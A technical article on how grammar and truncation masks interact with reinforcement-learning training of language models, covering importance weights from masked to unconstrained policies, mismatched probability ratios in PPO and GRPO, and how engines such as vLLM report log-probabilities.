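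Each configuration was trained once and tested on ten random test sets, so the error bars reflect the choice of test examples and not the variation between training runs. A gain of 22.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, but the gain of 1.0 point on WoS at 1B could be.

These results show that mismatched masking is compatible with large improvements under the mask, but not that it helped. The ablations, including those in the appendices, vary the number of samples, the beam width and the balance of the two rewards. None keeps the unmasked reward while putting masked log-probabilities in the loss, which would separate the argument's use in the reward from its use in the loss. Tuccio and colleagues describe GrammarRL as shifting probability towards outputs that are both grammatical and correct, but every evaluation keeps the grammar on, so the decoder cannot choose an ungrammatical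 token, whatever the value of Z.

The KL penalty is another reason to measure Z. For each candidate, the penalty is the log-probability under the trained model minus that under the frozen one. If the program differentiates this expression as written, the gradient is 0.02 × ∇log π however close the two models are, which is equivalent to subtracting 0.02 from every advantage. This gradient averages to zero over samples from π, but to 0.02 × ∇log Z over samples from the masked policy, so minimising the loss pushes Z down, even at the first token. The effect is small compared with advantages of around one, but the group baseline does not cancel it. The penalty that DeepSeekMath introduced with GRPO uses a different formula, whose gradient is zero while the two models agree.

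## Importance weights from the masked to the unconstrained policy

Masked rollouts measure the model's reward with the mask on, but a developer may want to improve a different reward, such as the one with the mask off. Importance weights can correct for the difference if the sampler can produce everything the target policy can. The right weight depends on which policy's reward the gradient should improve.

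### Three possible targets

There are three candidates:

- The unconstrained policy, π, can produce invalid responses, so its expected reward depends on how the reward function scores them.
- The masked policy, π^m, samples step by step under the mask.
- The conditional policy is π restricted to complete valid responses. It gives a valid response y the probability π(y) / P_valid, where P_valid is the total probability of all valid responses under π. Rejection sampling, which samples without a mask and discards every invalid response, draws from this policy.

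For one-token responses, the masked and conditional policies are identical. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how they differ for longer responses, using a grammar that accepts 17 five-digit binary strings: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position. The last column of the table adds a reward of 0.5 for 00000, 0.4 for each other valid string and 0 for invalid strings.

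| Policy | Probability of 00000 | Each other valid string | All 15 invalid strings | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1/32 | 1/32 | 15/32 | 0.22 |
| Masked | 1/2 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Conditional | 1/17 | 1/17 | 0 | 0.41 |

The masked sampler starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces it to complete the string 00000, so that string has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

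The choice of target policy can reverse the direction of an update. Under the masked and conditional policies, a string that starts with 0 always gets a reward of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for a string that starts with 1, so both gradients make 0 more likely as the first digit. Without the mask, only one in 16 continuations of 0 is valid, so the expected reward after 0 is about 0.03 and the gradient makes 0 less likely.

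The grammar comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on Mixtral. When asked for a binary string that ends with a 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time without a mask. With the mask, it did so only 30% of the time, because so many runs got stuck on 00000.

Alpay and Senturk prove that the two constrained policies assign the same next-token probabilities at a given prefix exactly when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid response. Otherwise, the KL divergence between them at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest chance to the smallest. In the 17-string example, the chances are 1 and 1/16, so the bound is 2.77, while the actual divergence is 0.75.

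### The product of the allowed masses

Since π^m = π / Z at each step, the importance weight of a valid response is the product of Z over its steps:

W(y) = π(y) / π^m(y) = Z(s₁) × Z(s₂) × … × Z(s_T)

For 00000, Z is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so W = 1/16. For a string that starts with 1, every Z is 1, so W = 1. The average of W over masked rollouts is (1/16 + 1)/2 = 17/32, which equals P_valid. As long as every masked rollout finishes, we can therefore average W to estimate how often the model would produce a valid response without the mask.

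The weight W cannot exceed 1, because no Z does, so it avoids the common problem of importance weights becoming very large. But it can become very small. If Z is 0.9 at each of 100 steps, W is about 0.000027.

Masking at a single step can cause most of the distortion. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) describes a code model that has to complete a call for the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. Its most probable completion, `matrix_rank`, no longer exists in that version. The second most probable, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is valid and has a probability of 19.21%, while `matrix_power`, which computes something else, has 0.20%. The mask allows the prefix `matrix_` because some valid names start that way. But after that prefix, the model puts 99.59% of its probability on the forbidden token `rank`, and masking that token leads it to write `matrix_power` instead. Masked sampling produces the wrong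 function 57.70% of the time and the right one 20.12% of the time. Dividing the unmasked probabilities by the masked ones gives W ≈ 0.0035 for `matrix_power` and 0.95 for `linalg.matrix_rank`, so weighting the samples by W would correct the error.

### The cost of uneven weights

When weights differ widely, a few rollouts largely determine the estimate. The effective sample size, (ΣW)² / ΣW², measures this effect. It equals the number of rollouts if all weights are equal and falls towards 1 if one weight dominates. For example, if one of eight 100-token rollouts has Z = 0.95 at every step and the other seven have Z = 0.9, the first has 223 times the weight of each of the others, and the effective sample size is 1.06. The effective sample size depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so eight weights of 0.000027 have an effective sample size of 8 even though they shrink the gradient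 almost to nothing.

The upper limit on W also limits how much weighting can reduce the effective sample size. Since W² is never larger than W, the effective sample size in a large batch is at least P_valid times the number of rollouts, which is how many responses rejection sampling would keep. In the 17-string example, 100 masked rollouts have an effective sample size of about 56, and rejection sampling would keep 53. This lower bound is weak when P_valid is tiny. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a problem where only 2 of 500 unmasked samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fitted the grammar.

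Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that accurate estimation takes roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. For the conditional policy, D is at most log(1/P_valid) because W cannot exceed 1. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, prove that D grows in proportion to log(1/P_valid) for some models and constraints. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that D averages the logarithm of the weights, so it is less sensitive to rare, large weights, which can make the variance infinite even where D is finite. The variance is always finite for the conditional policy because its normalised weights never exceed 1/P_valid. For the unconstrained policy, D is infinite because the masked sampler never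 produces an invalid response.

#### Self-normalised weights

A common remedy for tiny weights is to divide each one by the sum of the weights in the group. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) does this at inference and then redraws responses in proportion to the normalized weights.

Self-normalising the weights biases the estimate in small groups. With a single rollout, the normalised weight is always 1 and makes no correction. In the 17-string example, the expected estimate of the probability of 00000 is 0.50 with one rollout, 0.28 with two and 0.13 with four. The true value under the conditional policy is 0.06.

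Dividing the weights by their sum also changes the target of the estimate, and a larger group does not correct this. The raw weights average P_valid, not 1, so normalising them divides the estimate by P_valid and turns it into an average over the conditional policy. In the three-token example, every rollout has W = 0.2, so normalising cancels the weights entirely.

The gradient for the conditional policy follows from log π(y) − log P_valid, the logarithm of its probability for y. The gradient of log P_valid is the average of ∇log π over valid responses, and subtracting it has the same effect as subtracting the mean reward:

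gradient = average over the conditional policy of (R − mean reward) × ∇log π(y)

Mismatched masking with a group baseline computes this too, apart from the weights. The term that survives at later tokens moves probability to forbidden tokens after a below-average prefix, and it is therefore correct for a developer who plans to use rejection sampling. If the model breaks the grammar more often after a bad start, rejection sampling discards more of its bad responses and the average reward of the rest goes up. A developer who plans to run the model without a filter would not want that update.

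#### Per-token weights

Another remedy is to weight each token only by the Z of its own step. PPO and GRPO similarly apply their probability ratios token by token, as do several later variants listed in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026). Per-token weights vary far less than their product, but they don't account for how often the unconstrained policy would reach the prefix or how often it would complete the response after the token.

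In the 17-string example, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, both digits are legal at the first step, so the per-token weight there is 1. With that weight, the expected gradient on the logit of 0 is +0.025. The full product of weights gives −0.092, the correct value for the unconstrained policy when invalid strings earn 0. The per-token approximation gets the sign wrong because the mask removes probability only after the first digit.

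### Responses the sampler never produces

Importance weighting requires full support. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) defines this, for policies that choose among actions, as the sampling policy giving a positive probability to every action that the target policy can take. Masking deliberately violates this condition, so the weighted average omits the unsupported actions, and the size of the error depends on their expected reward.

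In the three-token example, the weighted reward of the masked rollouts is 0.75 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.15. The true expected reward of the unconstrained policy is 0.15 + 0.80 × R(f), where R(f) is the reward for the forbidden token. This is 0.95 if R(f) is 1 and −0.65 if R(f) is −1, but the masked rollouts are the same in both cases. No choice of weights can recover R(f), because weights only rescale observed rewards.

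According to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), learning can fail catastrophically under these conditions. If the rewards in the example are changed so that a earns 0 and b earns −1, the weighted estimate is 0.25 × 0.2 × (−1) = −0.05. A policy that always chose f would have an estimated reward of 0, because the estimate counts unobserved actions as zero. An optimiser could therefore raise the estimate by moving all the probability to f, the forbidden token.

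### When every invalid response has the same score

The problem disappears if the developer already knows the missing reward. The following is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Suppose that every invalid response scores the same constant c, as it would if a parser rejected it and the reward function returned 0. The expected reward of the unconstrained policy is then

J = Σ π(y) R(y) + c × (1 − P_valid) = c + Σ π(y) (R(y) − c)

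where both sums run over valid responses only. The constant c has no gradient. Applying the policy-gradient identity to the rest, and replacing π(y) with W(y) × π^m(y), gives

∇J = average over masked rollouts of W × (R − c) × ∇log π(y)

The program computes log π without the mask and treats W as a fixed number, through which it does not differentiate.

In the three-token example, W is 0.2 for both legal tokens. The gradient of log π is (0.85, −0.05, −0.80) for a and (−0.15, 0.95, −0.80) for b. The table shows each gradient multiplied by the token's masked probability, by W, and by R − c.

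| | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | (0.1275, −0.0075, −0.12) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.1275, −0.0075, −0.12) |
| c = −1 | (0.255, −0.015, −0.24) | (−0.0075, 0.0475, −0.04) | (0.2475, 0.0325, −0.28) |

Sampling without the mask gives the same totals. With c = −1, the mean reward is 0.15 − 0.80 = −0.65. The gradient for the logit of f is its probability times its advantage, 0.80 × (−1 + 0.65) = −0.28. The logit of b now rises because b's reward of 0 is above the mean.

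#### The baseline sets the penalty

The formula also explains some of the behaviour of mismatched masking. Without a baseline, mismatched masking gave an expected gradient of (0.6375, −0.0375, −0.60), which is the c = 0 total divided by Z. It therefore updates a one-token response as if forbidden tokens had a reward of zero. Shifting the legal rewards from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 made the update more favourable to the forbidden token f, because the legal rewards each fell by 1 while f's implied reward stayed at 0.

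Subtracting a baseline has the same effect as changing c. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.75 gives the gradient for the case where forbidden tokens earn 0.75, the same as the average legal answer. The total becomes (0.0375, −0.0375, 0), and the model no longer learns to avoid f. The baseline therefore determines how strongly the update penalizes invalid responses, and adding W to GRPO while keeping the group mean would remove the intended penalty.

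#### A weak signal where the model needs it most

For one-token responses, the expected gradient on the forbidden logit is

−(1 − Z) × Z × (mean masked reward − c)

With c = −1 and a mean masked reward of 0.75, the push away from the forbidden token has size 0.28 at Z = 0.2, 0.017 at Z = 0.01 and 0.00017 at Z = 0.0001. A model that nearly always chooses the forbidden token is therefore barely pushed away from it. Long responses have the same problem even if each step is mostly legal, since the weight falls to 0.000027 after 100 steps at Z = 0.9.

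Unmasked sampling has the same small expected gradient but is much less convenient. At Z = 0.0001, only one in 10,000 unmasked rollouts would be valid, so nearly every GRPO group would consist of invalid responses with equal rewards and would produce no update. With masking, each rollout contributes a small gradient.

A harsher penalty strengthens the signal. Setting c = −1,000 would bring the gradient at Z = 0.0001 back to about 0.1. But R − c would then be 1,001 for a and 1,000 for b, so a good legal answer and a bad one would get almost the same weight in the update.

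Assuming that all invalid responses get the same score suits a parser that accepts or rejects, but it suits a reward model less well, since an invalid response might be a correct answer in the wrong format or nonsense. If the scores of invalid responses vary, the masked rollouts contain no information about which ones are worse.

### The same correction at inference

Several decoding methods use these quantities to draw from the conditional policy without changing the model. Park and colleagues call the task grammar-aligned decoding. To sample a token correctly, a decoder has to multiply its probability by the chance that an unmasked continuation would end in a valid response. Their algorithm, ASAp, works in four steps:

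1. It assumes that this chance is 1 for every allowed token, which is plain masking.
2. It samples a response and records how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens along the way.
3. It works backwards through the response and lowers its estimates accordingly.
4. It samples again with the new estimates.

In the 17-string example, one sample of 00000 lowers the estimate for a first digit of 0 from 1 to 1/16, the product of the allowed masses. The probability that the next sample starts with 0 is then 1/17, which is correct.

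Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but convergence can be slow on real grammars. They drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp returned a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it returned a correct program 69 times, compared with 363 times for masking.

DISC, a method from Ye and colleagues, samples a response under the mask, multiplies the allowed masses to get W, and accepts the response with probability W. Accepted responses follow the conditional policy exactly, because π^m × W = π. After K rejections, DISC draws K new responses and picks one with self-normalised weights. The expected number of samples stays below about 3.7 / P_valid however large K is. On six datasets for matching a mention in a text to the right Wikipedia page, one model's average score rose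 from 0.768 with masking alone to 0.800 with DISC at K = 4. On eleven document-retrieval datasets, the average rose from 0.616 to 0.640. Most of the gain came from raising K from 1 to 2.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the correction during generation. It keeps several partial responses, called particles, weights each one at every step and redraws the set in proportion to the weights. If tokens are sampled from the masked policy and prefixes are scored by the model's own probability, the weight at each step is Z. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on translating questions into SQL with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy was 59.8% with one particle and 67.2% with eight. The paper's own method adds a small auxiliary model that estimates the chance of a valid completion, and reached 69.1% with eight particles.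 On a function-calling task, this method took three to ten times as long per token as unconstrained generation.

They also found that masking doesn't guarantee a valid response within a length limit. In the function-calling task, with JSON output, a 128-token limit and four particles, about 5% of masked outputs broke the constraint, because a mask can let a JSON object keep growing without ever being closed. The formula for W doesn't cover unfinished rollouts, so a trainer would have to score them separately.

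Other methods try to avoid repeated sampling. AdapTrack, by Li and colleagues, goes back and changes an earlier token when the model puts most of its probability on forbidden continuations. It improved on masking by up to 7.84% on HumanEval, a standard test of code generation. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps rejection sampling but avoids prefixes that have already proved invalid. Özgü and colleagues train a small classifier on 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar to predict from the parser's state whether a response will be valid. Correcting with this classifier brought the output distribution closer to the conditional policy than masking did on 12 of 14 grammars. The method took 2.5 seconds per response, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp.

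None of these methods changes the model's parameters. GrammarRL, the closest training method, has no importance weight in its loss. Tuccio and colleagues did test weights at inference, as an alternative to training. They drew ten masked responses from the 1B model and ranked them by how well the original input could be reconstructed from each. Adding the correction for masking lowered the score from 0.346 to 0.302 on sign-language glosses, but raised it from 0.430 to 0.442 on classifying abstracts and from 0.488 to 0.511 on extracting names. The correction brings the ranking closer to the model's own distribution, so mixed results are plausible for a small model whose own preferences are often wrong. No one appears to have tested the weighted gradient for a constant penalty in RL training of language models.

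## Probability ratios when sampler and trainer treat the mask differently

The allowed mass, Z, can also enter an update as an unintended importance weight. PPO and GRPO multiply each token's advantage by its probability ratio, which should equal 1 before the first gradient step on a batch. If only one of the two probabilities includes the mask, the ratio starts at Z or 1/Z, and clipping affects good and bad answers differently.

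### Two programs with the same parameters

Most RL systems for language models use two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts, and a separate trainer runs the model over the finished text again to compute log-probabilities and gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. For some tokens, the engine gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave 0. In this problem, called training-inference mismatch, the trainer treats the rollouts as samples from its own policy, although they came from a different one.

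The RL guide for SGLang, another open-source engine, attributes the drift to differences in low-level code and in how the programs batch their work. SGLang has a deterministic mode that reduces the drift, but the drift disappears completely only if the trainer uses the same deterministic code.

Rounding errors raise the ratio for some tokens and lower it for others, whereas a missing mask shifts the ratio for every allowed token at a position by the same factor and always in the same direction. Deterministic code cannot close the gap from a missing mask, because the two programs are correctly computing different quantities. The engine has to apply the mask to sample legal tokens, but the log-probabilities that the engine reports and the trainer computes may each include the mask or omit it.

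### The four ratios

Write "new" for the trainer's current parameters, which give the numerator of the ratio, and "old" for those that generated the batch, which give the denominator. Let r^m be the ratio with the mask in both places, π^m_new / π^m_old. Substituting π = Z × π^m gives all four cases:

| Numerator | Denominator | Ratio | Value before the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Masked | r^m | 1 |
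| Unmasked | Unmasked | r^m × Z_new / Z_old | 1 |
| Unmasked | Masked | r^m × Z_new | Z |
| Masked | Unmasked | r^m / Z_old | 1/Z |

For token a in the three-token example, the probability is 0.75 with the mask and 0.15 without it, so the four starting ratios are 1, 1, 0.2 and 5.

Because the denominator of the probability ratio is fixed, the ratio's gradient is the ratio times the gradient of the log of its numerator. The numerator therefore determines whether forbidden logits receive a gradient. The denominator affects only the size of the update and whether clipping removes it.

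When the numerator and denominator are both unmasked, the ratio starts at 1 but diverges from the masked ratio as the policy is updated. The earlier update on b, with an advantage of −0.75 and unmasked log-probabilities, raised a's masked probability from 0.75 to 0.87 and lowered its unmasked probability from 0.15 to 0.10, while Z fell from 0.20 to 0.12. At the next gradient step on the same batch, a's masked ratio is 1.16 and its unmasked ratio is 0.68. Only the unmasked ratio is outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping is meant to limit how far the policy moves from the one that produced the samples, but here it would act on a change in Z that has no effect on what the masked sampler generates.

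Forced tokens are the extreme case. If the mask allows only a closing brace, the brace's masked probability is always 1, so its masked ratio is exactly 1 throughout training. Its unmasked ratio is Z_new / Z_old, which depends only on the allowed mass.

### Clipping with a misplaced Z

PPO's objective for a token is the smaller of r × A and clip(r) × A. When the clipped term is smaller, r is outside the clipping range, so the objective is constant and the token has no gradient. The calculation below shows the first step with ε = 0.2 and Z = 0.2.

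1. With an unmasked numerator and a masked denominator, r = 0.2 and clip(r) = 0.8. For an advantage of +1 the terms are 0.2 and 0.8, so the objective uses the unclipped term and the token keeps a fifth of its gradient. For an advantage of −1 they are −0.2 and −0.8, so the objective uses the clipped term and the gradient is zero.
2. With a masked numerator and an unmasked denominator, r = 5 and clip(r) = 1.2. For an advantage of +1 the terms are 5 and 1.2, and the gradient is zero. For an advantage of −1 they are −5 and −1.2, and the token gets five times its normal gradient.

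The next table applies this to the earlier batch of three a's, each with an advantage of 0.25, and one b with an advantage of −0.75. The last column is the average update per rollout to the logits of a, b and the forbidden token f.

| Ratio | Good answers | Bad answers | Average update on a, b, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked / masked | × 1 | × 1 | (0.19, −0.19, 0) |
| Unmasked / unmasked | × 1 | × 1 | (0.19, −0.19, 0) |
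| Unmasked / masked | × 0.2 | 0 | (0.032, −0.002, −0.030) |
| Masked / unmasked | 0 | × 5 | (0.70, −0.70, 0) |

With the unmasked numerator and masked denominator, the model learns slowly and, while Z is low, only from its good answers. The group baseline no longer cancels the ∇log Z term, because the bad answers that would have balanced it contribute no gradient. The leftover term lowers f, so this mistake accidentally teaches the model the constraint. As Z rises, the ratio approaches 1, and bad answers start to contribute once Z exceeds 0.8.

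The reverse mistake does not shrink in this way, because a masked numerator gives f no direct gradient and so nothing systematically raises Z. The model keeps learning only from its bad answers wherever Z is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. With two legal tokens, the update still goes in the right direction, because moving away from b means moving towards a. With a hundred, the update would mostly move probability from a bad answer to whichever others were already likely. The objective also does not cap the multiplier for bad answers, which would be 100 at Z = 0.01.

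Top-p truncation causes much smaller errors. With p = 0.95, Z is at least 0.95, so the ratio starts either between 0.95 and 1 or between 1 and about 1.05, which is within the clipping range. This offset still uses up part of the range in advance. For example, a ratio that starts at 0.95 reaches 0.8 after the token's probability has fallen by 16% instead of 20%.

### Corrections for off-policy data

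Many trainers recompute the log-probability of every sampled token before the first update and use the result, instead of the engine's value, for the PPO denominator. The numerator and denominator then come from the same program, normally with the same treatment of the mask, and the ratio starts at 1. A second ratio, the recomputed probability divided by the engine's, corrects for the mismatch between the programs. *Rollout Correction*, part of the documentation for the open-source RL library verl, calls this the decoupled mode. The library's bypass mode skips the recomputation and uses the engine's probability in the denominator, which causes the clipping problem above if the masks differ.

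In the decoupled mode, the misplaced Z moves into the second ratio. To correct for mismatch, Yao and colleagues recommend truncated importance sampling, which multiplies the update by this ratio up to a cap. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a March 2026 survey of 16 open-source RL libraries, lists eight that offer some form of importance-sampling correction.

Suppose the engine reports masked probabilities and the trainer computes unmasked ones. The weight is then Z = 0.2, the cap has no effect, and good and bad answers both keep a fifth of their gradient. This weight corrects from the masked to the unconstrained policy, within the limits of per-token weights, as intended if the developer wants to improve the model without the mask. If the model will be deployed with the mask, the weight only slows learning at the positions where the constraint matters most.

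If the engine reports unmasked probabilities and the trainer computes masked ones, the weight is 1/Z, or 5 when Z = 0.2. The correct weight is 1 because the samples came from the same masked policy that the trainer differentiates, and no target policy justifies a weight of 5. The survey gives a cap of 5 for one library, AReaL. With that cap, a token at Z = 0.2 would keep its weight of 5, and a token at Z = 0.01 would have its weight reduced from 100 to 5.

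Some corrections discard data instead of reweighting it. verl can reject tokens or whole responses whose ratio falls outside set thresholds. For example, if the engine applies the mask and the trainer doesn't, a lower threshold of 0.5 would reject every token sampled where Z was below 0.5. A response-level threshold applies to the product of the token ratios, which shrinks quickly. At Z = 0.9 per token, the product reaches verl's numerical floor of about 2 × 10^−9 after 190 tokens.

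*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a filter called Off-Policy Sequence Masking, which masks the loss and has no effect on sampling. The trainer averages log(π_old / π_new) over the tokens of a response, using the probabilities that the engine returned for π_old. If the average exceeds a threshold and the advantage is negative, the trainer drops the response from the policy loss. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while a bad response that the current policy is unlikely to produce can mislead it.

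If the engine returns masked probabilities and the trainer computes unmasked ones, the average includes −log Z for every token. The six-token JSON response from earlier, whose opening brace had an unmasked probability of 0.01, would score 4.6 / 6 = 0.77 even if the other tokens agreed perfectly and no parameter had changed. The filter would count this as drift and remove the response only if it was wrong. If only the trainer applies the mask, each token contributes log Z, which is negative, so a response could drift a long way before the filter removed it.

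Filters of this kind can change results considerably. *CARM* (2026), which proposes another response-level filter, tested DeepSeek's choice to remove only mismatched responses with negative advantages. On Qwen3.5-9B, with the filtering score and threshold held fixed within each task, removing all mismatched responses gave 75.6% on the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 to 2026, while removing only those with negative advantages gave 60.3%. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the results were 50.6% and 42.2%. The experiment used CARM's filtering score instead of DeepSeek's and did not vary the sampling mask. But because the choice of which responses to discard had such a large effect, a mask gap that influences this choice is unlikely to be harmless.

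A logged metric can reveal the gap. *Training inference mismatch*, from the documentation of Swift, another training library, describes one that estimates the KL divergence of the engine's policy from the trainer's by averaging log(π_engine / π_trainer) over sampled tokens. If the engine applies the mask, the trainer doesn't, and the two otherwise agree, the metric averages −log Z, which is 1.61 in the three-token example and at most 0.05 under top-p with p = 0.95. With the reverse mistake, it averages log Z and is negative. A true KL divergence is never negative, so if the metric stays below zero over many batches, the engine's reported probabilities are not the ones it sampled from.

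### Keep Sampling Mask

According to DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report, training becomes unstable when the sampler chooses from a truncated set of tokens but the trainer's policy covers the whole vocabulary, because this mismatch violates the principles of importance sampling. DeepSeek's remedy, Keep Sampling Mask, is to save the sampler's set of allowed tokens and reuse it in the trainer, so that the numerator and denominator of the probability ratio cover the same tokens.

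Tokens that the sampler masked never occur in a rollout, so the trainer never has to compute their ratios. The tokens that do occur have a defined ratio, but it starts at Z. Hugging Face's survey instead explains the problem by calling the ratio undefined for the masked tokens.

The trainer has to use the saved set because a recomputed set can exclude the sampled token. In the three-token example, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps f and a. Suppose the engine samples a, and an update then changes the unconstrained probabilities of a, b and f to 0.07, 0.02 and 0.91. Now f alone reaches 0.9, so a trainer that recomputed the truncation would set a's probability to zero and its log-probability to minus infinity. With the saved set, a's masked probability falls from 0.158 to 0.071, and the ratio is 0.45.

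DeepSeek uses the same approach for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Small numerical differences can cause the trainer to send a token through different subnetworks than the engine did, so the trainer reuses the engine's routing. DeepSeek calls this step crucial for stable training. For the sampling mask, it claims only that top-p sampling combined with Keep Sampling Mask "effectively preserves language consistency", meaning that the model does not drift between languages in a response.

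DeepSeek published no ablation for that claim. A comparison would need at least three runs: one without truncation, one with truncation alone, and one with truncation plus the saved mask. Without these runs, we can't tell whether the benefit comes from the corrected ratio or from truncation itself, which keeps stray tokens in other languages out of the rollouts. The training also rewarded language consistency on reasoning and agent tasks, which could be another cause. The argument for matching the two token sets is mathematically sound, but the size of the practical benefit is unknown.

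### Storing the mask or rebuilding it

When Hugging Face surveyed the 16 libraries, none could pass a sampling mask from the engine to the trainer. Engines returned the token IDs, the log-probabilities and the reason for stopping. According to the survey, adding the mask would change every library's data flow.

By November 2026, at least one system reused the sampler's mask in the trainer. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models with 9 to 397 billion parameters that operate desktop software and websites. Its RL stage renormalises likelihoods over the recorded set of tokens instead of deriving a new top-p set from the trainer's logits. The system stores the IDs of the surviving tokens in a list, with offsets marking where each position begins.

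Storing the mask as a list of allowed token identifiers saves a lot of space under truncation. A mask with one bit per vocabulary entry takes 19 kilobytes per position for a vocabulary of 152,000, or 190 megabytes for a response of 10,000 tokens. If truncation leaves 20 tokens per position on average, a list of four-byte identifiers takes 0.8 megabytes for the same response. A list works less well for a grammar, because almost the whole vocabulary may be legal inside a JSON string.

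A grammar mask, however, doesn't need to be stored, because it depends only on the text so far. The trainer can run the same grammar over the finished response and get the same masks, even after the parameters change. Banned-token lists are even simpler to reproduce. Only truncation masks depend on the logits, which change when the model is updated.

The trainer can also recompute the truncation from its own logits, which requires no change to the engine. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils*, a module of the NeMo RL library, applies the same top-k and top-p settings to the trainer's logits and blocks the gradient for every token it filters out. The result is correct when the trainer's logits closely match the engine's, as they may when the trainer makes one update per batch. After further updates, the recomputed truncation risks excluding a sampled token, as in the example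 above.

Recomputing also uses a lot of memory, because top-p sorts the vocabulary at every position. With four-byte values and eight-byte indices, sorting 152,000 entries at 32,768 positions at once would take about 60 gigabytes. NVIDIA's module processes 256 positions at a time, which takes about half a gigabyte.

The same principle applies to masks that come from outside the model. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) trains a model that first picks a conversational strategy from a list of labels and then writes its reply. A trie (a tree of the permitted spellings) restricts the label. The trainer computes the label's old and new probabilities within that restricted set, and the reply's over the full vocabulary. It also excludes forced formatting tokens from the loss. Their gradient would be zero with masked log-probabilities, but with unmasked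 ones they would have contributed ∇log Z.

### What an engine returns

Matching the masks requires knowing what the engine's log-probabilities include. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) says that, in its own RL procedure, the recorded sampling probabilities must include every transformation applied before sampling and the renormalisation that follows. Engines don't necessarily return such values by default.

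vLLM's sampler documentation distinguishes "raw" log-probabilities, the default, from "processed" ones. The sampler computes raw values before it applies the list of allowed tokens, removes banned words, applies penalties such as the repetition penalty, divides the logits by the temperature, and truncates with top-k or top-p. It computes processed values from the logits after these steps. When processed values are requested, the truncation code in version 0.22.1, *topk topp sampler*, returns those logits to the sampler along with the sampled token.

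Grammar masks are an exception, because vLLM applies them before the sampler runs. In the model-runner source, `sample_tokens` calls `apply_grammar_bitmask`, which edits the logits, and then passes them to the sampler. The raw log-probabilities therefore already reflect the grammar mask. This code is from the V1 engine in vLLM's rolling "latest" documentation, so the order may differ in an older installation.

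| Step | In raw log-probabilities | In processed log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar or schema mask | Yes | Yes |
| List of allowed tokens | No | Yes |
| Banned words | No | Yes |
| Penalties and temperature | No | Yes |
| Top-k and top-p | No | Yes |

The same rule can thus produce two different log-probabilities, even though the sampler behaves identically. If a grammar forbids f in the three-token example, vLLM's default log-probability for a is log 0.75 = −0.29. If a list of allowed tokens forbids f instead, the default is log 0.15 = −1.90. Suppose the trainer uses the engine's value as the denominator of the ratio. If the trainer ignores the mask, the ratio starts at 0.2 with the grammar and at 1 with the list. If it applies the mask, the ratio starts at 1 with the grammar and at 5 with the list.

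A run that combines a grammar with top-p is harder to classify. The raw value includes one mask but not the other, so the ratio's denominator matches neither the unconstrained policy nor the distribution the engine sampled from.

What the default returns has also changed. According to a comment in the sampler's code, the previous generation, V0, computed log-probabilities from the logits it used for sampling, after penalties and temperature. Yao and colleagues reported in August 2025 that V1 could not return the true sampling probabilities, and they patched it to do so. That same month, LeonEricsson (2025), a contributor adding truncated importance sampling to the TRL library, wrote that TRL should switch to vLLM's processed values but put off the change because vLLM had not yet released them. A training program written for one version could therefore get a different denominator after an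 upgrade, without any error message.

Processed values correct only the denominator, and the trainer still needs the mask to compute the numerator. Developers of RL libraries have put more work into truncation than into structured output. NVIDIA's module has settings for top-k, top-p and temperature, but none for a grammar or a list of allowed tokens. If a developer turns on a JSON schema in the engine without changing such a trainer to match, the trainer computes log-probabilities over the full vocabulary, or over a truncated set that ignores the schema. In the decoupled mode, this is mismatched masking with an extra weight of Z, because vLLM's default value includes the grammar. In the bypass mode, clipping also removes bad answers from the gradient wherever Z is below 0.8.

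To check whether the engine and the trainer treat the mask the same way, a developer can compare their log-probabilities at a position where the schema allows only one token, before the first update on a batch. A value of exactly 0 includes the mask, and a negative value does not. If only one of the two values includes the mask, the ratios start at Z or 1/Z wherever the schema forbids a token that the model might otherwise have produced.

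## What happens to the unconstrained policy

Rollouts show only how the masked policy behaves, even if the sampler and the trainer apply the same mask. The unconstrained policy matters whenever a developer removes the mask, replaces it or leaves it out by mistake. A single masked update lowered the unconstrained probability of the forbidden token f from 0.80 to 0.75 without changing its logit. Such changes add up over a training run, but without the mask the model can still choose f about as often as the legal tokens.

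### Training the example to 99%

Suppose the three-token example has independent logits and the trainer uses masked log-probabilities. Each expected update raises the logit of the rewarded token and lowers the other allowed logit by the same amount, so the product of the two exponentials stays at 3 × 1 = 3. The exponential of f stays at 16. Given the masked probability of the rewarded token, these two facts fix all the other probabilities:

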